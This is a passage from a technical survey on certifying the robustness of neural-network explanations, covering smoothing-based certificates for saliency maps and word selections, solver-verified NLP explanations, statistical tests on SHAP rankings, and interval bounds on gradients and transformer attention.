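Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, sought to bound how much the whole map of real-valued scores can change. They measure the cosine similarity between the maps before and after the image changes, which is 1 if the maps are proportional and 0 if they are at right angles. They average each map over noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r around the image. When the image moves, the ball moves with it. The overlap between the old and new balls contributes equally to both averages, so only the parts outside the overlap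 can make the averaged maps differ. If A is the largest difference these parts allow and ‖h‖ is the length of the original averaged map, Wang and Kong claim that the cosine similarity is at least ‖h‖/√(‖h‖² + A²).

For ImageNet, Wang and Kong report bounds between 0.17 and 0.30 for ℓ2 changes of 0.5 to 2.0, at about 15 seconds per image. Even a similarity of 0.30 is a weak guarantee, since it corresponds to an angle of more than 70 degrees. The derivation also wrongly assumes that the most damaging difference is at right angles to the original map. If the map has length 1 and A is 0.5, the formula gives a bound of 0.894, but a difference that points slightly backwards lowers the similarity to 0.866. If A exceeds the length of the map, the difference can reverse the map completely. By the formula, even a bound of 0.30 means that A is about three times the map's length, so the ImageNet figures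 guarantee nothing. Wang and Kong checked their bounds for handwritten digits against 200,000 attacked images and found no violation, but attacks can miss the worst case.

Measures that weigh all features equally can also misjudge whether a map has kept its top features. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, show two altered maps of the same image. The one closer to the original kept only 36% of the top 50 pixels, while the more distant one kept 92%. They propose measuring thickness, the average gap, over nearby inputs, between the scores of the top features and those of the rest. They train the network to have large gaps and low curvature instead of smoothing the map. Under attack, the share of top-50 features that stayed in place rose from 59% to 86% on handwritten digits and from 46% to 72% on ADHD, one of their two graph datasets. On the digits,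 though, penalizing curvature alone gave 85%.

Despite the title, a large average gap does not certify the ranking, because a single nearby input can still reverse it. Chen and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of steps the attacker they model needs to either swap a top feature with a lower-ranked one or give up, but a defender would need a lower bound.

### A certified label for every pixel

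Anani and colleagues return to the two labels and apply the segmentation method of Fischer and colleagues to them. They treat the attribution method as a black box that assigns each pixel to one of two classes. On each noisy copy, they mark the top K percent of pixels as 1 and the others as 0. They then use the votes across copies to label each pixel "important" if the probability of a 1 exceeds a threshold τ, or "not important" if the probability of a 0 exceeds τ. Otherwise the method abstains, and the pixel appears grey on the map.

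This requires no comparison between pixels, so the factor of 2 in the floor function disappears. The radius is the one for a two-class classifier, with τ as the vote share:

R = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

The standard setting is σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75. Since Φ⁻¹(0.75) is about 0.674, the radius is 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10 for every pixel that gets a label. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, this allows an average change of at most 0.07 brightness steps per colour value, about three times what Levine and colleagues covered.

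The majority vote stays fixed within the certified radius, but its margin can shrink. Suppose a pixel is in the top K percent on 76% of noisy copies. At the edge of the radius, this share could drop to 51%. The majority would still be "important", but a map recomputed there would leave the pixel grey because its share is below the threshold. So the new map can have more grey pixels than the old one, but no pixel can switch from "important" to "not important". The share of labelled pixels is therefore not certified.

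Raising the threshold τ increases the certified radius but reduces the share of pixels that can be certified. Setting τ to 0.95 would raise the radius to 0.25, but when Anani and colleagues tried this, no method had any certified pixels. They used only 100 noisy copies of each image, and with a permitted error of 0.001, even 100 identical votes establish a probability of only 0.933. Certifying a single pixel would require at least 135 copies, and certifying a whole map would require more because of the correction for multiple tests.

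#### Comparing twelve attribution methods

The certificate works for any attribution method, so Anani and colleagues could compare twelve of them. They fall into three families:

- Backpropagation methods pass information from the class score back towards the input. They tested the plain gradient, guided backpropagation (which keeps only positive gradients), integrated gradients, input times gradient, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which redistributes the class score backwards layer by layer.
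- Activation methods combine the internal feature maps of a late layer. These were CAM, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Layer-CAM.
- Perturbation methods hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. Occlusion slides a small mask across the image, whereas RISE averages over thousands of random masks.

The five ImageNet classifiers were ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, although LRP and CAM were not run on the transformer. The 100 test images came from photographs that ResNet-18 and VGG-11 classified with high confidence, so the results may be worse on harder images. Each method ran at two places in the network: the input, where every pixel gets its own score, and the last layer with a spatial grid, whose scores must be stretched to the size of the image. The transformer's grid at that layer is only 14 × 14.

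The first of three measures was the share of pixels that got a label. The second measured localisation, using two-by-two grids of photographs from four different classes. It was the fraction of the pixels certified as important for one class that lay in the photograph of that class, so chance is 25%. The third was how quickly the model's confidence fell as the certified important pixels were deleted, starting with those still certified at the smallest K.

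At the input layer, RISE had the largest share of certified pixels at every radius, and LRP came second. Integrated gradients, input times gradient and the other gradient methods had almost none, because noise changes the ranks of their pixels so much that few stay on the same side of the cutoff. RISE and LRP also located the right photograph almost perfectly when K was 10%, and deleting their certified pixels reduced the model's confidence fastest. The LRP maps were the most detailed. For a photograph of a fish, the certified pixels covered the whole fish at K = 50% and narrowed to its eye at K = 5%.

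Anani and colleagues attribute RISE's advantage over occlusion to its random masks. The coarseness of the masks may also contribute. RISE draws them on a 6 × 6 grid, with cells about 37 pixels wide, and blurs them, while the occlusion window is 16 pixels wide. A map made from broad, blurred masks has little fine detail for noise to disturb. Certifying RISE takes a lot of computation, since 6,000 masks for each of 100 noisy copies require 600,000 runs of the model per image.

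The localisation scores count only certified pixels, so a very sparse explanation can still score highly. On ResNet-18, the plain gradient had the highest localisation score of the backpropagation methods at the input layer, even though hardly any of its pixels were certified. The few that were certified were in the right place.

Almost all methods had more certified pixels at the final layer than at the input, and most localised well there. The activation methods improved greatly, though they performed poorly on the transformer. On the four convolutional networks, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation had the highest certified shares but localised no better than chance. Their final-layer maps are nearly constant, grid-like patterns, which are trivially stable in the same way as a blank map. Anani and colleagues trace these patterns to the networks' pooling layers.

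Only the localisation test showed that the maps from these two methods, the most certifiable in the comparison, carried almost no information about the object. The deletion measure missed this because removing their certified pixels made the model's confidence drop steeply. The drop apparently occurred because cutting a regular grid of holes into an image disrupts the classifier wherever the holes are.

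## Certifying which words explain a text prediction

Gaussian noise works for pixels but not for words, which can't be changed by small amounts. Randomly hiding words instead also gives a certificate. It covers whether the prediction from a given selection of words stays the same as the classifier receives more of the text, but not the selection itself.

### Smoothing by hiding features

Xue and colleagues call their method multiplicative smoothing (MuS) because it multiplies each feature by a random 1 or 0 instead of adding noise. It works with any classifier that returns class probabilities. The smoothed version keeps each feature with probability λ, blanks out the rest, and averages the class probabilities over the random masks. Testing an explanation involves hiding all the features it did not select, then applying the masks to those that remain.

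The guarantee comes from counting masks. Suppose λ = 0.25 and there are 64 equally likely masks, so that each word is visible in 16 of them. Adding a word to the explanation changes the classifier's input only in those 16. The other 48 masks hide the new word, so the classifier's output stays the same. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the average for any class can move by at most 16/64 = 0.25. In general, adding r words moves each averaged probability by at most λr. The smoothed classifier therefore has a Lipschitz constant of λ, the most that its output can change per added word.

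In the worst case, the leading class loses λr and the runner-up gains λr. If their averaged probabilities on the explanation alone are p_A and p_B, the prediction survives every addition of up to

r = (p_A − p_B) / (2λ)

words. With p_A = 0.85, p_B = 0.10 and λ = 0.25, this gives r = 1.5, which covers any one added word but not two.

The argument works even if the masks don't hide words independently, which makes it possible to avoid sampling. With 64 features, independent masks would require 2⁶⁴ runs for an exact average. Xue and colleagues instead give each feature a fixed offset and draw one random number for the whole mask. They add the number to every offset, wrap the result around at 1, and keep each feature whose result is at most λ. This produces only 64 different masks, so they run the classifier on all of them. The certificate therefore holds with certainty, unlike those based on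 Gaussian noise, although it still applies only to the smoothed classifier.

Adding noise to the mask would not work here because it would turn some of the zeros that hide unselected features into nonzero numbers, letting information from those features leak into the classifier's input.

### Small radii and lost accuracy

The gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so no certified radius can exceed 1/(2λ). The limit is one added feature at λ = 0.5, two at 0.25 and four at 0.125. Above λ = 0.5, not even one added feature can be certified, because each feature is visible in more than half of the masks. The proof must hold for any classifier, including one that switches its answer whenever a particular word is visible, and adding that word would then switch the averaged answer too.

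At λ = 0.25, a radius of two requires the classifier to be completely certain under every mask, and a radius of one requires a gap of 0.5. Such gaps are hard to reach because the masks also hide three quarters of the explanation. In the image experiments, Xue and colleagues divided each picture into 64 patches and typically selected 16. At λ = 0.25, the classifier receives about four of those at a time.

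The guarantees are worse for short texts. In the review "The plot was dull but I loved it", again with "loved" as the explanation, suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 1 when it receives "loved" and 0.5 on a blank text. At λ = 0.25, "loved" is visible a quarter of the time, so the averaged probability of "positive" is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. The gap between "positive" and "negative" is 0.25 and the radius is 0.25/0.5, or half a word, which is too small to guarantee anything. Lowering λ doesn't help, because the gap shrinks in the same proportion. In general, if a classifier splits evenly between the two labels on blank text, the radius can't exceed half the number of selected words.

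Xue and colleagues tested the vision transformer ViT and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and the language model RoBERTa on classifying the sentiment of tweets. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for every λ. Their attribution methods included LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on randomly altered copies of the input, and SHAP, which averages how much the prediction changes when a feature is added to random subsets of the others.

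The authors' blog, DebugML, shows that for ViT with the top quarter of SHAP scores and λ = 0.125, about 20% of 2,000 images had an explanation that recovered the full image's class and had a certified radius of at least 1% of the image. One patch is 1.6% of the image, so at most about a fifth of the images had a guarantee that covered even one extra patch. On 250 images, an attack that searched for harmful additions suggested that explanations could often tolerate additions of up to half the image. The search may have missed some harmful additions, but the certificate seems very conservative.

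Accuracy falls as λ falls, most of all for ResNet-50. Xue and colleagues describe the overall loss of accuracy as small, but Jin and colleagues later found that the small values of λ needed for useful certificates, such as 0.25, reduce accuracy significantly. They found that accuracy declines more gradually for ViT and RoBERTa than for the ResNets, probably because transformer training involves random masking.

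### Estimating a share of the additions

Jin and colleagues leave the classifier as it is and relax the guarantee. Their Stability Certification Algorithm (SCA) estimates the stability rate, the share of all additions of up to r features that preserve the prediction. It draws N additions at random, runs the classifier on each, and counts how often the class matches the one for the explanation alone. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

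N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = δ = 0.1, the number of samples needed is 3.00/0.02, or 150. It doesn't depend on the model, the length of the input or r. If 145 of 150 additions preserve the prediction, the estimate is 96.7%, and one can be 90% confident that the true rate is at least 86.7%.

A second theorem covers the case where every sampled addition preserves the prediction. It requires

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε),

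which is only 22 samples for the same ε and δ. If more than a tenth of all additions changed the prediction, 22 random draws would miss all of them with a probability below 0.9²² = 0.098.

Jin and colleagues define hard stability to mean that no addition changes the prediction, but this second result, which they present as a certificate of hard stability, allows some additions to change it. They divide each image into 196 patches and select 49, which leaves 147 hidden. There are 529,544 ways to add up to three of these, and an ε of 0.1 allows about 53,000 of them to fail. If exactly one failed, the explanation would not be hard stable, yet 22 draws would miss the failure 99.996% of the time. Finding it with 90% confidence would take about 1.2 million random draws, more than twice as many runs as checking every addition once.

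The theorem itself is correct, since it states only that a random addition fails with probability at most ε. This soft guarantee needs fewer samples because it applies only when all the samples agree. Jin and colleagues used 150 samples for both versions in their experiments. If all 150 agree, the share of failures is below 1.5% with 90% confidence, which still allows about 8,000 failing additions.

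Most additions are as large as the limit allows, so the stability rate also gives very little information about small ones. Even if all 147 single-patch additions changed the prediction, as one did for the goldfish, the rate would drop by only 0.03 percentage points. Jin and colleagues mention a stricter variant that estimates a separate rate for each number of added features and takes the lowest.

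One can check all 147 single additions, which takes fewer runs than the 150 samples. Xue and colleagues did this in one of their experiments. In a short text, checking larger additions is also feasible. For a tweet of 40 tokens with 10 selected, there are only 466 ways to add up to two tokens, and checking them all gives a hard guarantee for the original classifier, without smoothing.

### Results on images and tweets

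Jin and colleagues tested ViT, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 on 2,000 ImageNet images, and RoBERTa on 10,653 tweets from six tasks in the TweetEval collection, such as detecting irony or hate speech. They compared LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, the gradient-based method MFABA and random selection, taking the top quarter of the features from each.

On the vision models, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, followed by the gradient-based methods, and all of them beat random selection. Explanations that highlight much the same part of a picture can still have very different stability rates. In one such pair on DebugML, the rate for adding up to two patches is 0.37 for LIME and 0.76 for SHAP.

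On RoBERTa, the methods were hard to tell apart, possibly because a tweet classifier often gives the same label whichever tokens it receives. If randomly chosen words do almost as well, a high stability rate is weak evidence that the selected words matter. The rate also compares each prediction with the prediction for the explanation alone, not for the full text. If a classifier labels "loved" as negative and keeps that label when other words are added, the explanation scores well even if the classifier labels the full review positive.

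Jin and colleagues report that SCA certifies much more than MuS, whose guarantees disappear beyond a radius of 1/(2λ). The comparison favours SCA because it uses a stricter measure for MuS. The MuS rate is the share of inputs that are hard-stable, meaning that no addition of up to r features can change the prediction. The SCA rate is the average share of additions that preserve the prediction. If 5% of additions changed the prediction on every input, the SCA rate would be 95%, but no input would be hard-stable. On RoBERTa, MuS was competitive at small radii, but only with λ = 0.125.

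### Why mild smoothing can help

SCA doesn't need smoothing, but Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, often raises the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. The ResNets gained most among the vision models, and RoBERTa gained more than ViT.

Their explanation rewrites the classifier as a sum over sets of words. For a given text, let h(S) be the score of one class when only the words in the set S are visible. Any such function has exactly one expansion of the form

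h(S) = Σ w(T), summed over all sets T contained in S.

In the monotone basis, the weight w(T) is what the words in T contribute together, beyond the contributions of T's smaller subsets, and it counts only when all of them are visible. If smoothing keeps each word independently with probability λ, all |T| words survive with probability λ^|T|, so smoothing multiplies w(T) by λ^|T|. At λ = 0.75, the weight of a single word shrinks to 75% of its original value and that of a three-word combination to 42%.

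Smoothing can remove isolated failures. The classifier described earlier answers "negative" only on the input "was dull loved". At λ = 0.75, 42% of the masks keep all three words, and the classifier answers "positive" on the other 58%. The smoothed classifier therefore answers "positive" on this input, and the explanation "loved" holds under all 29 additions of up to two words. MuS couldn't have certified this, since its largest radius at λ = 0.75 is 0.67.

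Jin and colleagues use this idea to bound the share of additions that can change the prediction. Let γ be the distance the score can move before the predicted class changes, and let Q be the total size of the weights that an addition activates, averaged over all additions. The share is then at most Q/γ. Smoothing multiplies each of these weights by λ or less, so the bound falls to λQ/γ.

Their proof has a gap because it counts only sets made up entirely of added words. In the example, the decisive set also includes the selected word "loved", so their formula would predict no change. Including such mixed sets in Q closes the gap and keeps the factor λ, since each set still contains at least one added word.

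A more serious limitation is that the bound uses the same γ before and after smoothing, but smoothing also shrinks the weights of the selected words, which can bring the score closer to the boundary between classes. In the earlier example with a blank text, the probability of "positive" fell from 1 to 0.625. So the theorem doesn't prove that smoothing makes predicted classes more stable. The evidence that it does comes from experiments on 200 images and 200 tweets, with randomly selected features as the explanations.

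### Is a high share enough?

Jin and colleagues argue that a probabilistic guarantee is more useful than a strict one that covers almost nothing. The probabilistic guarantee applies to the classifier people actually use, works for large additions, and can separate better explanation methods from worse ones. They note that medical imaging, drug discovery and autonomous driving already use probabilistic guarantees. They concede that their certificates are "statistical rather than robustly adversarial" and may be insufficient when the stakes are high.

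The argument against probabilistic guarantees is that an adversary needs only one failure. The adversary here is more likely to be someone who presents a misleading explanation than someone who attacks the deployed classifier, since the classifier already receives every word. Suppose a company explains a decision with 10 of a text's 40 tokens and leaves out the one token that always reverses the prediction when added. Only 9.6% of the possible additions of up to three tokens include it, so the stability rate can still be 90%. For an image with 49 of its 196 patches selected, a decisive patch appears in only 2% of such additions, so the rate can be 98%.

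In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) studied Anchors, a method that selects words so that the prediction usually survives when a language model replaces the others. Its precision is the share of replacements that preserve the prediction, much like a stability rate. They tested how much high precision guarantees by using a solver, a program that either proves a statement or finds a counterexample, to check whether any replacement within a set region could change the prediction. For each word outside the explanation, the region was the smallest box around the embeddings of its 15 or 25 nearest words.

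On film reviews, the Anchors for a small fully connected network had an average precision of 99.6%, but only 12.5% were robust throughout the region. For a convolutional network, the average precision was 99.5% and none were robust. On tweets, the precision was about 97%, and 7.5% and 5.4% of the Anchors were robust. These results are strong evidence against relying on average precision, though they come from only 40 texts per dataset, and some of the failures may lie at points in the boxes that match no real text.

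La Malfa and colleagues' own method finds the smallest set of words that guarantees the prediction for every point in the region. It starts with a candidate explanation and asks the solver for a counterexample. Any robust explanation must include at least one of the words that the counterexample changed, so the next candidate is the smallest set that contains at least one word from each counterexample found so far. When the solver proves that no counterexamples remain, the candidate is both robust and as small as possible. They also used a second algorithm, which searches for the largest set of words that can vary freely.

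The same search can start from an Anchor and find the fewest extra words that make it robust. It can also exclude certain words, such as the proper names in a film review. If no robust explanation exists without those names, changing only the names can flip the prediction, which indicates a bias. La Malfa and colleagues found such a case in a review that names the actress Salma Hayek and the director Julie Taymor.

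These guarantees are the strongest in this area, since they cover every point in the region and apply to the original network. But the networks had at most 20,000 parameters, thousands of times fewer than RoBERTa, and the texts had at most 100 words. Larger regions also make the search much slower. When La Malfa and colleagues widened the box around each embedding from 0.01 to 0.1, the average time of their faster algorithm rose from 8 seconds to 42 minutes. Some searches ran past the two-hour limit.

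Larger regions can also make the explanation useless. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest robust explanation at 0.1 was the entire review, which is trivially robust.

### When the selected words change from run to run

A stability certificate applies to one selection of words. LIME and SHAP use random samples to select the words, so a second run on the same text and model can return different ones. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) guarantees, with probability at least 1 − α, that the top K features are the ones that unlimited sampling would select. The guarantee can cover only which features are in the top K, or their order as well.

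The method treats each score as an average with a known sampling error. It tests whether the highest score is significantly above all the others, then whether the second highest is significantly above those below it, and so on, until it reaches a rank it can't verify. The tests assume that the scores are independent, unbiased and normally distributed.

If a test fails, more samples may settle it. To separate two features with scores φ₁ and φ₂, whose individual samples have variances s₁² and s₂², each needs roughly

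n = (z / (φ₁ − φ₂))² × (s₁² + s₂²)

samples, where z is 1.645 for α = 0.1. With scores of 0.30 and 0.25 and variances of 0.25, this is 541 samples per feature. Halving the difference quadruples the number, and no number of samples can order two features whose true scores are equal.

One can't keep sampling until a test succeeds, because each new attempt is another chance to succeed by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. When a comparison between two features fails, StableSHAP discards the samples for both and draws new ones. SPRT-SHAP keeps all the samples but uses a stricter test that stays valid whenever sampling stops. In their experiments, SPRT-SHAP often failed to verify the order of the top five features within its sample budget.

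They tested neural networks on five tabular datasets, including census and credit records, with 12 to 30 features each. Over 50 repeated runs on each of 30 inputs, the error rates of their methods never exceeded α. The tests also showed that ordinary SHAP rankings can be unreliable. On a German credit dataset with α = 0.05, their methods couldn't verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. Text may well be harder, since it usually has more features with similar scores.

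Sampling error is still a problem in recent work. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME's scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's between repeated runs. Changing LIME's random seed altered its rankings more than keeping the seed fixed and converting a person's age from an exact number into ranges.

Goldwasser and Hooker's guarantee covers only sampling error for a fixed input and model. Replacing a word with a synonym can still change a verified ranking. Retraining the model with another seed can also reverse the ranking, as Caraker and colleagues found for correlated features, because extra samples only make one model's scores more precise.

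## Bounding an explanation with interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic can certify the gradient map of the original network, whereas smoothing certifies an averaged map or classifier. Wicker and colleagues pass intervals forwards through the network to the prediction and then backwards to the gradient, which gives a box containing every gradient the network can have under the allowed changes. For an ordinary network, the box is usually too wide to be useful.

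### Intervals through the backward pass

Backpropagation computes the gradient from the output back to the input. At each layer, it multiplies by the weights and by the slope of the activation function. A ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative inputs, so its slope is known if its input interval from the forward pass lies entirely above or entirely below zero. If the interval contains zero, the method allows any slope in [0, 1]. The backward pass then multiplies these slope intervals by the weights, layer by layer.

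At the point (1, 0.5), the two ReLUs in f = relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂) receive 1.5 and 0.5. Both are on, so f equals 2x₂ near this point. The gradient is (0, 2), which gives x₁ no importance.

If each input can move by up to 0.2, the ReLU inputs lie in [1.1, 1.9] and [0.1, 0.9], so both ReLUs stay on and the gradient can't change. If each input can move by up to 0.3, the interval for the second ReLU becomes [−0.1, 1.1], so it may switch off. Allowing its slope s to be anywhere in [0, 1] gives a gradient of (1 − s, 1 + s), which lies in the box [0, 1] by [1, 2]. The second ReLU does switch off at (0.7, 0.8), where the gradient is (1, 1) and the two inputs are equally important.

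The box is still wider than necessary. Wherever the gradient exists, it is either (0, 2) or (1, 1), because the same slope appears in both scores. Interval arithmetic bounds each score separately, so the box also contains (0, 1) and (1, 2), which no input can produce.

The whole calculation costs about as much as four ordinary forward passes.

### From the box to a certificate

Suppose an attacker wants the gradient map to resemble a chosen target and succeeds if the mean squared error between them is at most τ. To rule this out, Wicker and colleagues find the point in the box closest to the target by moving each target score that lies outside its interval to the nearer end. If the mean squared error between this point and the target exceeds τ, no allowed change can succeed. In the example with 0.3, the closest point to the target (1, 0) is (1, 1), which gives a mean squared error of 0.5,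 so the certificate holds for any τ below 0.5.

The extra width puts the map (0, 1) inside the box, so the method can't rule it out, even though the map has an error of 0.5 relative to both real gradients.

An untargeted attacker only wants to change the map by more than τ. To rule this out, the certificate uses the point in the box furthest from the original gradient. For the original map (0, 2), that point is (1, 1), which has an error of 1, so the method certifies that the map never changes by more than 1. This is a stronger kind of guarantee than ruling out one target, since a map that can't reach that target may still change in other ways.

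### Changes to the weights

The same method covers changes to the model's weights. Wicker and colleagues cite attacks that alter the weights so that the network still predicts well but its explanations mislead, for example by hiding that it discriminates. They let each weight w vary between w − γ|w| and w + γ|w|, so γ = 0.025 lets a weight change by up to 2.5% of its size.

In the small example, all the weights are 1 or −1. With the input fixed at (1, 0.5) and γ = 0.025, both ReLUs stay active, but the gradient now varies because it is a sum of products of weights. The gradient's box is about [−0.10, 0.10] by [1.90, 2.10].

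Computing these products requires a rule for multiplying two matrices of intervals. For intervals with centres a and b and half-widths r and s, Wicker's group uses the centre ab and the half-width |a|s + r|b| + rs. This is easier to train with than comparing all four products of the endpoints. They describe the rule as exact unless one of the intervals is centred on zero, but it can also be loose in other cases. For [1, 3] times [1, 3], it gives [−1, 9], whereas the true products range from 1 to 9. The certificates are still valid when the rule is loose, but they are weaker than they could be.

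A weight certificate covers small edits but not retraining, which can change weights by far more than 2.5%. It also doesn't cover any change to weights that are exactly zero, because their intervals have no width.

### Training a network to have narrow boxes

To get useful certificates, Wicker and colleagues add the box's total width to the training loss as a penalty. In the small example, the penalty is 0 when the inputs can move by 0.2, and 2 when they can move by 0.3.

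The experiments used six datasets: Adult (census records used to predict income), German Credit, MNIST (handwritten digits), and three sets of small medical images from MedMNIST. On Adult and German Credit, the attacker tried to move gender into the five highest-scoring features. Only the networks trained with the penalty had meaningful certificates, and they lost no accuracy.

For the digits, the attacker's targets were small squares near the corners of the image. With a fully connected network, the certificate covered every possible image, so no input could bring the gradient map close to any of these targets. The penalty lowered accuracy by about 2 points for every 0.01 added to the training radius, which is how far each pixel can vary during training on a scale from 0 to 1.

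On the medical images, Wicker's group trained with a radius of 0.01 and tested with 0.025, which lets every pixel value change at once by up to about 6 brightness steps. Accuracy fell by 3% on chest X-rays, 5% on skin images and 20% on blood cells. The share of blood cell images with a certificate rose from 0 to 73%. The group expect better tuning to reduce the loss of accuracy.

For a colour image with 2,352 values, this change has an ℓ2 length of up to 1.2, about 40 times the radius that Levine and colleagues used for ImageNet. But the images and networks are small. The method as published doesn't handle pooling or batch normalization, which many image classifiers use, and Wicker's group couldn't scale it to networks such as VGG-16.

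Without the penalty, certificates were nearly always trivial. The ordinary X-ray classifier resisted the attacks well, but the intervals still couldn't certify it. A simpler penalty, on the size of the gradient near each training image, did much worse than penalizing the box, though it produced some certificates for a small digit network at half the test radius.

Interval training for predictions has a similar drawback. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos searched for the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy for each of the method's main variants, instead of comparing one setting of each. They found that many published settings were poorly tuned and that recent progress was smaller than the original papers suggested, especially for larger radii. Certified explanations need the same kind of comparison, since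 the losses on medical images were measured with only one choice of training radius and penalty weight.

### Easier to explain, or a different model?

The penalty pushes the network towards local linearity, because a penalty of zero around an image means the gradient is the same everywhere in that region. Wicker and colleagues show this on a toy dataset of two interleaved half-moons. As they increase the training radius, the boundary between the classes straightens, until the classifier is linear everywhere and can no longer follow the shape of the moons. Training for certified predictions doesn't have this effect. On the chest X-rays, it made the gradient boxes narrower than ordinary training did, but they were still about a hundred times wider than with the gradient penalty.

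A locally linear network really is easier to explain with a gradient. Suppose the interval for feature i has width δᵢ. If we use the gradient at x to predict the output at another point x′ in the region, the error is at most

Σ δᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|,

because the gradient stays inside the box all the way from x to x′. In the small example with 0.3, this limits the error to 0.6. At (0.7, 0.8) the gradient predicts an output of 1.6, and the true output is 1.5. So a narrow box guarantees more than stability, since it also limits how much of the network's local behaviour the map can miss.

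It is also a different model, as its lower accuracy shows, so its certificate doesn't apply to the network that ordinary training would have produced.

In one experiment, Wicker and colleagues altered the training labels of Adult and German Credit so that a sensitive feature predicted the outcome. That feature received a much larger share of the gradient in networks trained with the penalty than in those trained without it. The researchers suggest that local linearity makes the explanations better at revealing bias. The penalized networks may also rely more on the sensitive feature, since a nearly linear model has fewer other ways to fit the altered labels. These two effects can be hard to separate.

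*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training produces sparser saliency maps, which are more stable under noise but sometimes brittle. It also reports that combining adversarial training with smoothing of the network's internal feature maps makes the saliency maps more coherent.

Bounds on an explanation can also be used to change the model. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) use images in which people have marked the irrelevant parts, such as a coloured patch next to a skin lesion. An earlier method penalizes the gradient on these parts at each training image. They instead penalize the largest value this gradient could take when the irrelevant parts change, which they estimate by random sampling, by an attack, or by an upper bound from intervals.

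One test adds a grey patch to each MNIST image. During training, the shade of the patch reveals the digit, but at test time it is random. Accuracy on the group of images where each network did worst was 22% for ordinary training, 88% for the best earlier method and 95% with the interval bound. On real skin photographs, however, random sampling did better than the interval bound, with 78% against 72%.

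This use of intervals constrains the network less, because only the gradient on the features marked as irrelevant has to stay small, and the network can remain nonlinear in the relevant ones. On small skin images with added patches, the average gradient interval for the irrelevant features was 0.3% as wide as the one for the relevant features.

### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Mao and colleagues calculated how fast interval errors accumulate from layer to layer. For two untrained linear layers with a hidden width of 500, the smallest box containing every possible output is on average 5.6% as wide as the interval box. By their formula, the figure is at most about 0.3% for four layers of this width and 0.02% for six.

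Interval bounds are exact for two linear layers only if, for each input and output, the contributions through all the hidden units have the same sign, so that nothing cancels. For a network with d inputs and d outputs, this typically leaves only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined weight matrix free to choose. With 100 inputs and 100 outputs, that is 199 out of 10,000. This helps explain why interval training lowers accuracy so much. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2 brightness steps, Mao and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network was 81% accurate, but the smallest box containing its outputs was only 0.1% as wide as the interval box. Interval training raised that ratio to 80% but lowered accuracy to 63%.

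Gradients make the problem worse because errors accumulate in both the forward and backward passes. As the forward intervals widen, more ReLUs in the later layers may switch, and each adds an uncertain slope to the backward pass. The backward pass then adds its own errors as it goes back through all the layers.

Researchers bounded gradients before they used such bounds for explanations. *RecurJac* (2018) computed limits for each entry of a network's gradient matrix to bound how fast the network's output can change. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tightened such bounds by replacing constant limits with linear ones. Suppose a gradient J between −1.5 and 1.5 is multiplied by a ReLU's unknown slope, which is between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives limits of −1.5 and 1.5 for the result. The linear limits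 are 0.5J − 0.75 and 0.5J + 0.75, which are half as far apart and still depend on J.

One comparison used flat limits and sloping lines to bound the largest possible sum of absolute gradient entries. The bound from flat limits was about 4 times as large as the bound from sloping lines for a four-layer CIFAR-10 network, and about 12 times as large for a six-layer one. On a dataset with more classes, the ratio grew from 5 to 28. Even with sloping lines, the CIFAR-10 bound rose from 19,000 for four layers to about a million for six, although part of this increase could come from a larger true maximum.

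Splitting the problem into cases can tighten the bounds further. In the small example, treating "second ReLU on" and "second ReLU off" separately gives the two actual gradients exactly. But the number of cases can double with every uncertain ReLU. In 60 seconds of splitting, Shi and colleagues lowered the bound for a small fully connected digit network from 688 to 397, while the bound for a convolutional one fell only from 5,473 to 5,459.

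One can also certify only the sign of the gradient. For a classifier trained on the Adult dataset, Shi and colleagues checked whether the gradient for a feature stays positive over the feature's whole range, with the person's other details fixed. They proved that the predicted chance of a high income always rises with working hours for 98 of 100 people, with age for 40, and with capital gains for only 5.

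### What transformers add

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, contain several operations for which interval arithmetic works poorly. An attention head scores each token it can attend to by taking the dot product of that token's key vector and the current token's query vector. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors.

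Suppose a head attends to two tokens with equal scores, and each score can change by up to 0.5. Each weight then lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If both tokens have the value 10, the output is always 10, because the weights add up to one. Interval arithmetic allows both weights to be low or both to be high, so it gives an output range of [5.4, 14.6].

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that the product of query and key is harder to bound than the softmax. If the scores lie in known intervals and the values are fixed, sorting the values is enough to find the exact worst case. But when the query and key can both vary within boxes, finding the worst case is NP-hard even for two tokens, so no fast method can be exact for every head unless P = NP. With a fixed query, the exact worst case is easy to compute. In GPT-2 small, the range of possible attention scores more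 than doubled when the query was also allowed to vary.

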